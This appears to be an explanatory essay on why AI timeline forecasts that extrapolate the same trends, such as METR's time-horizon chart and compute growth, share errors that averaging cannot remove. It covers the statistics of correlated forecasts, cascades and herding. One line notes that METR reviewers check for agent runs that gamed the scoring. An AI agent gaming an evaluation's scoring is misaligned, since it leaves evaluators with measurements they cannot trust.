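# Correlated error among AI forecasters who extrapolate the same trends

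## AI trend lines and the people who forecast from them

AI forecasters often extrapolate trends by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. Much of this work relies on a few series, especially the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete and the amount of computation that companies use to train a model. When many forecasters extend the same series, a flaw in the data or a change in the trend makes all their forecasts wrong in the same direction. These correlated errors matter to anyone who treats agreement among forecasters as evidence, or who averages forecasts in the hope that the mistakes will cancel.

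Three forecasts from early 2026 drew on the same chart of task lengths, published by the evaluation group METR. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than give up its AI coding tools. Both had moved their dates earlier by well over a year, largely because METR's chart had become steeper. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* used the chart to reach a median of about three years until artificial general intelligence. The milestones differ, but the dates fall within roughly two years of one another, and someone who came across them separately might count three forecasters who broadly agree. If the line on the chart is too steep, though, all three dates are too early, and a reader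 could not tell this from their agreement.

The dates drew closer still in the autumn. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that all six authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their five simple extrapolations pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They said the biggest single influence on their views was one METR report on how fast the AI company Anthropic was progressing, so it is unclear how much weight the agreement of six people and five methods deserves.

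### How METR builds a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Its chart plots the time horizon of AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. The 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time, so it is shorter.

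METR starts by timing people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a program can grade. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, gives the number of tasks as 228. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and uses expert estimates instead.

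Next METR connects the AI model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and lets the resulting agent try each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

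P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls off. When t equals h the formula gives one half. Setting it to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/β). With a β of 1, chosen here for easy arithmetic, an agent with a four-hour horizon at 50% has a one-hour horizon at 80%. If β were the same for every model, the two horizons would always stand in the same ratio and would double at the same pace. METR has found their trends to be very similar.

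This method puts GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest, so its horizon does not mean that it has an even chance on every two-hour task.

The time horizon is easy to misread in other ways. It describes how difficult a task is, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a human. The human is someone new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, who needs longer than a colleague who knows the code. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, which rarely comes with a full specification and an automatic grader. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

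Finally, METR turns the separate measurements into a trend by plotting each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitting a straight line. METR and the research group Epoch AI usually fit only the models that beat every earlier release, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on the models released up to March 2025, but the exponential fitted much better. METR has not adopted an S-shaped trend that eventually levels off, because it has seen no slowing. It adds that the early part of such a curve is a poor guide to where the ceiling lies, because small changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

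### The published doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found in March 2025 that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. By August 2025, Greenblatt was using doubling times of 210 days for the long run, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

METR revised its task collection at the start of 2026. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), and few were still hard for the best models. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* gives the doubling time under this version as about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for the 2025 models alone. A four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon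 by 8 a year, compared with 3.3 for a seven-month doubling time.

On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The measurements also have sizeable errors, especially at the top of the range, where METR calls anything above 16 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 unreliable.

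### Training compute, effective compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, measures an input to AI progress rather than a result. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. Companies have achieved this growth by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips.

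Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in software efficiency. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa, first author of the 2025 time-horizon paper, assumes that compute grows 2.6 times a year until 2029 and that software efficiency was growing 5 times a year in January 2026. Together, these rates give growth in effective compute of about 13 times a year. *METR Time Horizons* uses a rounder figure of ten. Effective compute can't be measured directly, because estimating how much computation an algorithm saves requires comparing models of equal ability, which in turn requires a measure of ability.

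One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150. The first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that September, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026.

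The ECI rises linearly while time horizons and compute grow exponentially, mostly because they are measured on different scales. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the ECI is a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. A forecaster who checks a time-horizon forecast against the ECI and effective compute is therefore comparing three closely connected quantities.

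### Who makes the forecasts

METR mainly publishes measurements, though its staff, including Kwa, also publish forecasts. Epoch AI collects data on compute, chips and benchmarks and projects the trends forward. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly publishes updates to its authors' forecast dates, along with the model behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of subject experts and of forecasters with good track records. The website Metaculus lets anyone enter a forecast and combines the entries into a community forecast. Some individuals also publish their own forecasts, such as Ryan Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. METR's chart has a wider audience than this group. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

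### How a line becomes a date

An extrapolated date needs a starting level, a growth rate and a threshold, the level at which the forecaster thinks the milestone arrives. If growth is exponential, then

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / starting level)

and the logarithm is simply the number of doublings still to go.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, includes a forecast based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 at present and 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. He assumed that uplift minus one, the part due to AI, doubles every five months. That part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting the milestone around May 2028. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which the update derives from surveys of Anthropic employees, moves the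 date to late 2027.

Time horizons work the same way, except that the distance to the threshold is usually much longer. In the spring, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought AC would require from three years to one year. The table shows how long it would take to reach each requirement starting from an 80% horizon of one hour, a figure chosen for illustration. A working year counts as 2,000 hours.

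| Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for a one-year horizon | Wait for a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 6.4 years | 7.3 years |
| 4 months | 8 times | 3.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 3 months | 16 times | 2.7 years | 3.1 years |

The growth rate affects the forecast date far more than the threshold does, though forecasters argue a good deal about thresholds. Tripling the threshold adds less than a year in any row. If the starting level or threshold is wrong by a factor of two, the date shifts by one doubling time, but an error in the doubling time adds up over every doubling. Going from one hour to one working year takes eleven doublings, so a one-month error in the doubling time moves the date by eleven months.

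Starting levels can still jump. In January, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast where it would be by the end of the year, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 in case the recent, faster pace was real. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours. The model came out two and a half months after its predecessor, with a gain that would have taken almost nine months at the old rate. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

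More elaborate models let the growth rate change, for instance because AI speeds up AI research or because each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. How much easier is a judgment call, and Kwa points out that this one parameter could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures Project's model. His own model leaves out time horizons for that reason, but it still has a start, a rate and a threshold. In his model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate is between a quarter and a half in January 2026 and rises along a logistic curve as effective compute grows. Under his range of assumptions, going from 50% to 99% takes between a thousand and a few hundred million times more effective compute. If effective compute grows steadily by 13 times a year, that takes 2.7 to 7.5 years. When growth is allowed to vary, his median date for 99%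 automation is in 2032.

The AI Futures Project's August update used three methods to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on time horizon, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that they "gave basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident as a result. The methods draw on different data, but each one estimates only how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires. The model then uses a single projection of effective compute to work out when AI will reach that amount. If that projection rises too fast, all three dates will be too early.

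## Why averaging does not remove a shared error

The average of several forecasts usually has a smaller error than a typical individual forecast, because some forecasts are too high, others are too low, and their errors partly cancel. Only errors that differ between forecasters can cancel. Averaging the AI Futures Project's three dates for the Automated Coder would not reduce any error from the compute projection they share.

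### The variance of an average

Suppose n people forecast the same quantity. Each person's error has two parts:

eᵢ = c + uᵢ

Here c is the shared error, which is the same for everyone, and uᵢ is the individual error of forecaster i. If the whole group uses a doubling time that is too short, that mistake belongs to c. If one member misjudges how long a time horizon the milestone requires, that mistake belongs to uᵢ. The error of the group's mean is then

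c + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

The individual errors shrink as the group grows, but c does not depend on n at all.

To put numbers on this, assume that errors average out to zero over many forecasts and that every forecaster's error has the same variance, s². Let r be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Since the individual errors are unrelated to c and to one another, two forecasters' errors vary together only through c. The variance of c is therefore rs², which leaves (1−r)s² for the individual part. Averaging n unrelated errors divides their variance by n, so

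variance of the mean = s²[r + (1−r)/n]

With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, the bracket comes to 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64. The standard deviation of the mean's error is therefore 0.8s, a fifth less than a single forecaster's. If the ten errors were independent, it would be 0.32s, about two thirds less. A constant bias that all the forecasters share, such as a habit of dating everything too early, adds further error that averaging does not reduce.

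Real forecasters differ in skill, and some pairs have more in common than others. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, proved that the formula still gives the variance of the group's mean exactly if s² is the average of the members' variances and r is the average covariance between pairs, divided by s².

### How many independent forecasts a group is worth

The mean of m independent forecasts has an error variance of s²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective number of independent forecasts:

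m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

Ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent ones. With a correlation of r, adding forecasts raises this number toward 1/r but never above it, so at 0.6 even a thousand forecasts are worth less than 1.7 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
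| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Even a small correlation between forecasters' errors greatly reduces the benefit of averaging a large group. At a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to detect in practice, averaging a hundred forecasters reduces error only about as much as averaging 17 independent ones.

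The effective number comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They studied a decision maker who consults several sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to many variables. They found the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low", and showed that the value of each further source can fall quickly. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, summarised the result as saying that one more correlated expert usually adds very little. They also showed that Clemen and Winkler's formula can give bizarre answers when one forecaster's error can be predicted almost entirely from the others'. The version with equal variances and equal correlations still gives a sensible answer at that extreme, because it counts the group as exactly one forecaster when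 r is 1.

The benefit of adding a forecaster therefore depends heavily on how correlated their errors are with the group's. If an eleventh forecaster joins the ten in the example, with the same error variance but no correlation with the rest, the simple average of all eleven is worth about 1.9 independent forecasts. That is more than the group could reach by adding any number of forecasters like the first ten. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a similar finding from Hogarth's 1978 analysis, that adding an expert who lowers the average correlation within a group can be worth more than adding the one with the best individual record.

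Economists' forecasting records go back far enough to measure r. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, collects forecasts from about 40 economists each quarter. Using surveys from 1968 to 2023, Diebold and his coauthors estimated a correlation between errors of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead the economists forecast. By the formula above, 40 growth forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and 40 inflation forecasters to between 1.5 and 1.7.

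Most of the gain from averaging comes from the first few forecasters. For growth forecasts at the shortest range, the average forecast of five economists had 84% of the squared error of a single economist's, and the average of fifteen had 82%. For inflation, the figures were 66% and 61%. Diebold and colleagues concluded that five to ten representative forecasters capture nearly all the benefit.

Reported correlations are also high in other fields. Broomell and Budescu list earlier results of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated its yearly sales of advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. That figure measures how closely the estimates agreed, not how closely their errors were correlated.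 Perfect forecasters would agree completely and have no errors to correlate. The survey of economists is the better guide because Diebold and colleagues compared its forecasts with what happened.

### Three dates from one doubling time

Forecasts of AI progress share this kind of error when they assume the same wrong growth rate. Suppose the best AI agents have a time horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR can measure reliably. One forecaster estimates when the horizon will reach 1,000 hours, another when it will reach 2,000, and a third when it will reach 4,000. All three assume that the horizon will keep doubling every four months, as it has recently, but from now on it actually doubles every seven months, its long-run rate.

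| Horizon to reach | Doublings needed | Forecast | True date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 6 | 24 months | 42 months | 18 months early |
| 2,000 hours | 7 | 28 months | 49 months | 21 months early |
| 4,000 hours | 8 | 32 months | 56 months | 24 months early |

Each doubling takes three months longer than the forecasters expect, and this error adds up over the six, seven or eight doublings in each forecast. The forecasts span only eight months because 1,000 and 4,000 hours are two doublings apart and every forecaster allows four months per doubling. The span would be the same if the four-month rate were correct, so it can't be used to detect that the group's forecasts are almost two years too early.

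The same arithmetic gives a rough value for r. Suppose now that the forecasters are all predicting the date of one milestone, about seven doublings away, but disagree about the horizon it requires. If their common doubling time is typically wrong by one month in either direction, the shared error has a standard deviation of seven months. If each forecaster's threshold is typically wrong by a factor of two, that adds an individual error of about four months. The correlation is 49/(49 + 16), or 0.75. The typical error is 8.1 months for a single forecaster and 7.4 months for the mean of three, and adding more forecasters would never bring it below seven.

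The correlation also rises with the distance to the milestone, so averaging helps least with the most distant dates. This happens because errors in the growth rate, unlike errors in the threshold, build up with each doubling. The same assumptions give a correlation of 0.36 for a milestone three doublings away and 0.88 for one eleven doublings away.

A reader who judges a group's accuracy by how closely its members agree will be overconfident. The shared error moves every forecast by the same amount, so the spread reflects only the individual errors. In the earlier example of ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.6, the forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 0.63s around their own mean. Dividing that by the square root of ten, the usual way to estimate the uncertainty of a mean, gives 0.2s. The actual uncertainty is 0.8s, four times as large.

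### The diversity prediction theorem

People who favour combining forecasts often cite a result by the social scientist Scott Page, the diversity prediction theorem. For any set of forecasts of one quantity,

squared error of the mean = average squared error − spread

where the spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own mean. The proof takes one step. Each forecaster's error is the distance from the forecast to the group's mean plus the distance from that mean to the truth. If one squares this sum and averages over the group, the cross term vanishes, because the distances to the mean add up to zero.

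Suppose the three forecasters above are all dating a milestone that in fact requires a 2,000-hour horizon and so arrives after 49 months. Their forecasts of 24, 28 and 32 months are early by 25, 21 and 17 months. The average squared error is about 452. Subtracting the variance of the forecasts, about 11, leaves 441, the squared error of the mean forecast. The mean forecast is therefore off by 21 months, while the root-mean-square error of the individual forecasts is 21.25 months, so averaging reduces the error by about a week.

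Suppose the middle forecaster instead uses a seven-month doubling time and answers 49 months. The three forecasts become 24, 49 and 32 months, with a mean of 35. The group is still 14 months early, but its members now differ by 25 months, and anyone who looked into the disagreement would soon trace it to the doubling time.

Reia and Fontanari (2020) point out in *Wisdom of crowds* that the spread and the average error cannot vary independently, so it is a mistake to read the theorem as advice to increase the spread. If one forecaster replaces a sensible date with a wild one, both the spread and the average error rise, and the mean may well get worse. Herding, in which forecasters move their answers towards one another, can narrow the spread without changing the mean. The theorem is an identity that holds for any set of forecasts once the outcome is known, including very bad ones.

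It also does not imply that the mean will beat most of the group. Reia and Fontanari examined nearly 10,000 sets of forecasts from the same survey of economists. The mean beat every participant in fewer than 2% of these sets and beat most participants in fewer than 70%. In one case, about 85% of the economists beat the mean.

The gain from averaging can be modest. In a larger analysis, *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022) examined 15,455 sets of forecasts for 20 indicators. The mean forecast was wrong by 20% on average, compared with about 22% for an economist picked at random and 15% for the most accurate economist in each set. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari thought it reasonable to treat the economists as independent, since none of them sees the others' forecasts. The correlations that Diebold and colleagues found in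 the same survey are strong evidence against that assumption, because economists can make the same error without seeing each other's forecasts.

The evidence is mixed on whether a group is more accurate when its members agree. Reia and Fontanari found that the mean tended to be further from the truth when the economists disagreed more, which would make agreement mildly reassuring. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari later cited that study but wrote that there was no meaningful correlation. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) used records of expert panels whose questions had since been answered and concluded that agreement among the experts did not predict a panel's performance.

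### When the average still beats its members

Averaging is still worthwhile when forecasters share an error. In *When is a crowd wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) defined a crowd as wise if a linear combination of its members' judgments, such as the mean, is expected to be closer to the truth than the judgment of a member picked at random. If every member is equally likely to be picked, the diversity prediction theorem guarantees that the mean's squared error is no larger than the picked member's expected squared error. They also considered a reader with some ability to pick the better members, and found that even when the judgments are biased and correlated, such a reader would need to pick a highly skilled judge almost every time to do better than the simple average.

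Suppose one of the ten forecasters has half the error variance of the other nine, and every correlation is still 0.6. The mean of all ten then has an error variance of about 0.60s², compared with 0.5s² for the best forecaster and s² for each of the others. A reader who tries to follow the best forecaster has to identify them correctly about 79% of the time to do as well as the mean. Few readers of AI forecasts could claim to do that, because few long-range forecasts have reached their target dates.

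The advantage of the average shrinks as errors become more correlated. If the correlation in this example is 0.8, the reader needs to be right only about 45% of the time. When much of the error is shared, finding out who has the better model of AI progress can help more than collecting ten more opinions.

Davis-Stober and colleagues also found that averaging works best when members' judgments differ systematically, with one person tending to be too high where another is too low, rather than when they are independent. This corresponds to a negative r in the variance formula. If the errors of two equally accurate forecasters had a correlation of −1, they would cancel completely.

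However, their definition compares the crowd with its members, so a crowd can be wise in this sense and still be badly wrong. The three forecasters who averaged 28 months for a milestone 49 months away are an example.

### When the shared input is good

Forecasters may share an input because it is the best one available, and the gain in accuracy can then outweigh the harm from correlation. The correlation r measures how much of the error is common to the group, and s² measures how large the error is. A good shared input can raise r while lowering s². Suppose ten forecasters use an excellent data series and have a typical error of six months each, with a correlation of 0.8. Another ten work from separate hunches and have independent errors, typically 24 months each. The mean of the first group has a typical error of 5.4 months. The mean of the second group has a typical error of 7.6 months,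 which is larger than that of a single forecaster in the first group.

The survey of economists also supports the objection. Diebold and colleagues link the higher correlation in growth forecasts to how hard it is to beat simple models that predict growth from its own recent values. Inflation is more complicated and forecasters use a wider range of models, so their errors have less in common. Economists agree most where they have a method that is hard to improve on, but that method still leaves large errors. At the shortest range, a typical growth forecast was wrong by about 4.3 percentage points at an annual rate, and averaging could remove little of that error.

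A forecaster who gives up a good series just to be different will usually become less accurate, and may also make the group's average worse. The harm from correlation comes when readers take the number of forecasters as a measure of certainty. A reader who treats the ten users of the excellent series as independent will expect their average to be within about 1.9 months of the truth, when its typical error is 5.4 months.

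## Shared evidence, deference and herding

Forecasters who extrapolate the same trend can arrive at similar dates even if they have never heard of one another. They may also agree because they listen to one another, or because they worry about how an outlying forecast would look. A reader cannot tell from the dates alone which of these happened, although it affects how much evidence is behind the agreement.

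### Four routes to agreement

The simplest source of correlated error is shared public evidence. Two people who each fit a line to METR's measurements get similar dates because they use the same data, though neither has influenced the other.

Deference means adopting all or part of another person's forecast because one trusts that person. Commenters discussed how this differs from sharing evidence under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, an October 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write. One argued that people defer only when they move towards someone's view because of who holds it, without engaging with the reasons, so adopting an argument one finds convincing is not deference. Another thought this distinction was hard to draw in practice. People hear technical arguments from others who have already selected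 them, so they may believe they are weighing an argument when they are mostly trusting whoever passed it on.

In an information cascade, people rationally ignore their own evidence after seeing what others chose. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the effect in 1992. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a line of people who must each adopt or reject something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private hint and sees the earlier choices, but not the earlier hints. Suppose, for illustration, that each hint is right 80% of the time.

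Ann goes first and follows her hint. Bob adopts if Ann adopted and his own hint is favourable. If his hint contradicts hers, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt. Carol, who is third, now faces odds of only 6 to 1 in favour, because Bob may have tossed a coin. An unfavourable hint of her own would cut the odds to 1.5 to 1, so she should adopt whatever her hint is. Others therefore learn nothing about her hint from her choice, and the next person is in the same position. Even if a thousand people follow, the chance that they are all correct stays at six in seven, or 86%. If they could see one another's hints, they would become almost certain of the right answer.

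People in a cascade are nearly indifferent between the two choices, so a little new public evidence can make everyone who follows switch to the other one. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite patients who turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

The example depends on people seeing only a yes or a no. If Bob had to state a probability, he would say 94% after a favourable hint and 50% after an unfavourable one, and Carol could tell which hint he had received. Forecasters who publish probabilities and reasons should therefore be less prone to pure cascades than people who only notice that their colleagues have dropped long-term projects.

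In reputational herding, people instead follow others in order to appear able. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled this in 1990 with managers. In their model, able managers tend to receive the same information while the others receive noise, so agreeing with a colleague looks like a sign of ability. If both are wrong, observers can blame a surprise that would have misled anyone. A manager who is wrong alone has no such excuse, so managers may follow a colleague despite having good evidence against the choice. In forecasting, herding means moving a stated forecast closer to other people's than one's own evidence warrants. Economists also use the word in several other ways. Banerjee's "herding", for example, is essentially what the other 1992 paper calls a cascade.

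Some forecasters have an incentive to move away from the crowd. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses a contest that rewards only the most accurate entrant. An honest best guess often lies near many rival guesses, so it is unlikely to win outright. A forecaster who moves further from the crowd, in the direction of their private evidence, is less likely to be close to the truth but has fewer rivals nearby. This leads to anti-herding, in which stated forecasts lie further apart than forecasters' beliefs. Lobo found this pattern in forecasts of a US manufacturing index and linked it to the rewards for having the single best forecast at a given moment.

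### Counting the same evidence three times

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that some milestone will arrive by 2030, and three forecasters who also started from even odds each say 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the three have separate evidence, and their errors are independent given the true answer, the reader should multiply the odds to get 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is about 98%. If all three read the same evidence in the same way, the second and third forecasts add no information, and the reader should stay at 80%.

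| How the three forecasters reached 80% | Odds the evidence supports | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each has separate evidence | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| Two have separate evidence and the third copies one of them | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Their evidence overlaps, with errors correlated at 0.6 | about 7 to 1 | 87% |
| All read the same evidence | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The figure for overlapping evidence uses the effective number of independent forecasts. If each person's evidence is a measurement with normally distributed errors, three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and the combined odds are 4 raised to that power. The average of the three forecasts is 80% in every row. Averaging is therefore too cautious when the forecasters have separate evidence, and multiplying the odds produces too confident an answer if they share it.

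Partial deference is harder to spot because the forecasts differ. Suppose one forecaster says 80%, and a second combines that forecast with separate evidence of the same strength and correctly arrives at 94%. A reader who treats the two forecasts as independent multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 16 to 1 and gets 98%. All the evidence together supports only 94%, because the second forecast already includes the first. The reader cannot correct the mistake unless the second forecaster mentions the first.

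### When people see each other's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how seeing other people's answers affects a group's estimates. They divided 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve. Each student sat alone at a computer and gave five successive estimates for each of six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Students learned nothing about the others' answers on two questions, saw the group's mean after each round on two, and saw everyone's estimates on the other two. They earned 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10% of the truth, with no reward for agreeing with the group.

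Most of the students' first guesses were too low and a few were enormous, so the ordinary mean did badly, but the geometric mean was closer to the truth than individual guesses in 77% of cases. Once students could see other people's estimates, they became more confident and the spread within groups shrank sharply, but the error of the group's average hardly changed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an observer had to include about one more estimate on each side to enclose it than in groups without any exchange.

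The design may partly explain the small improvement in the group average. A few enormous guesses usually made the mean that students saw too high, and it pulled their low estimates up towards the truth. The experiment also left out most of what forecasters share with one another, since the students exchanged numbers without reasons.

Farrell objected that seeing other people's estimates had made the individual students more accurate. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted this and pointed out that it follows from the diversity prediction theorem, which implies that if the spread of estimates falls and the mean stays the same, the members must become more accurate on average. Seeing the estimates therefore helped individual students, but an outsider who consulted all twelve got no better an answer and could be misled by their closer agreement into feeling more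 certain.

Later experiments found that influence can also make the average itself more or less accurate, depending on who has it. In an online experiment at the University of Pennsylvania, participants estimated quantities such as calories. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates improved in decentralised networks and got worse in centralised ones, where a few people have most of the influence.

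Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 tasks, and found that the effect of centralised influence depends on the group's first guesses. Centralised influence tended to reduce the group's error when some first guesses were wildly high, because giving extra weight to one person, who is probably not the wild guesser, dilutes the worst mistakes. Decentralised groups did better when few first guesses were extreme. Forecasters who combine dates with a median already have some protection against wild guesses, so they have less to gain from letting a few people dominate.

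Uneven influence between forecasters can make their average less accurate. If two forecasters have independent errors, each typically ten months, their mean is typically wrong by 7.1 months. If the second forecaster moves halfway towards the first, the second's typical error falls to 7.1 months, but the error of the mean rises to 7.9 because the first forecaster's error now makes up three quarters of it. If each instead moves halfway towards the other, they give the same date and the mean is unchanged, but readers lose the disagreement that was their only clue to how uncertain the forecasters were.

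Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found the same trade-off among people forecasting real quantities. They studied Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs predict company earnings, and could see whether each user had looked at the existing forecasts first. Across 2,147 earnings announcements, looking made individual forecasts more accurate and the consensus less accurate. Users with little information of their own might have been the ones who chose to look, so Da and Huang also ran experiments. They hid the existing forecasts from randomly chosen users, then let those users see them and revise their own. In a pilot with 13 companies, the consensus of blind forecasts was significantly better than the revised consensus ten times, worse twice and level once. In November 2015, Estimize began hiding the consensus from all users, and its consensus became more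 accurate over the following year.

The Estimize users whom others followed most were no more accurate than the rest, but when they forecast early, their errors tended to remain in the final consensus. On average, users gave their private information more weight than a perfect statistician would have, partly because the site's scoring rewarded boldness. Da and Huang call any weight on earlier forecasts herding. If herding instead means relying on others more than one's evidence warrants, these users were not herding, yet seeing each other's forecasts still made their average forecast less accurate.

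### Separating herding from shared information

Tightly clustered forecasts do not prove herding, because forecasters who read the same news will make similar forecasts anyway. *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) presents a test that allows for this. The test requires each forecast, the consensus at the time it was made, and the outcome.

Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is 30 cents a share, and an analyst's own evidence points to 40, with the outcome equally likely to fall on either side. An honest analyst says 40 and is too high half the time. An analyst who herds says 34, and the outcome will exceed 34 more than half the time. One who wants to stand out says 46 and will be too high more than half the time. Forecasts below the consensus work the same way in reverse. The test statistic is

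S = ½ × [P(outcome < forecast, given forecast > consensus) + P(outcome > forecast, given forecast < consensus)]

Honest forecasts give an S of one half, herding gives a lower value, and anti-herding gives a higher one.

Averaging the two probabilities protects the test from shared errors. If an unforeseen recession makes 70% of forecasts too high, both among those above the consensus and among those below it, the first probability is 0.7 and the second is 0.3, so their average, S, is still one half.

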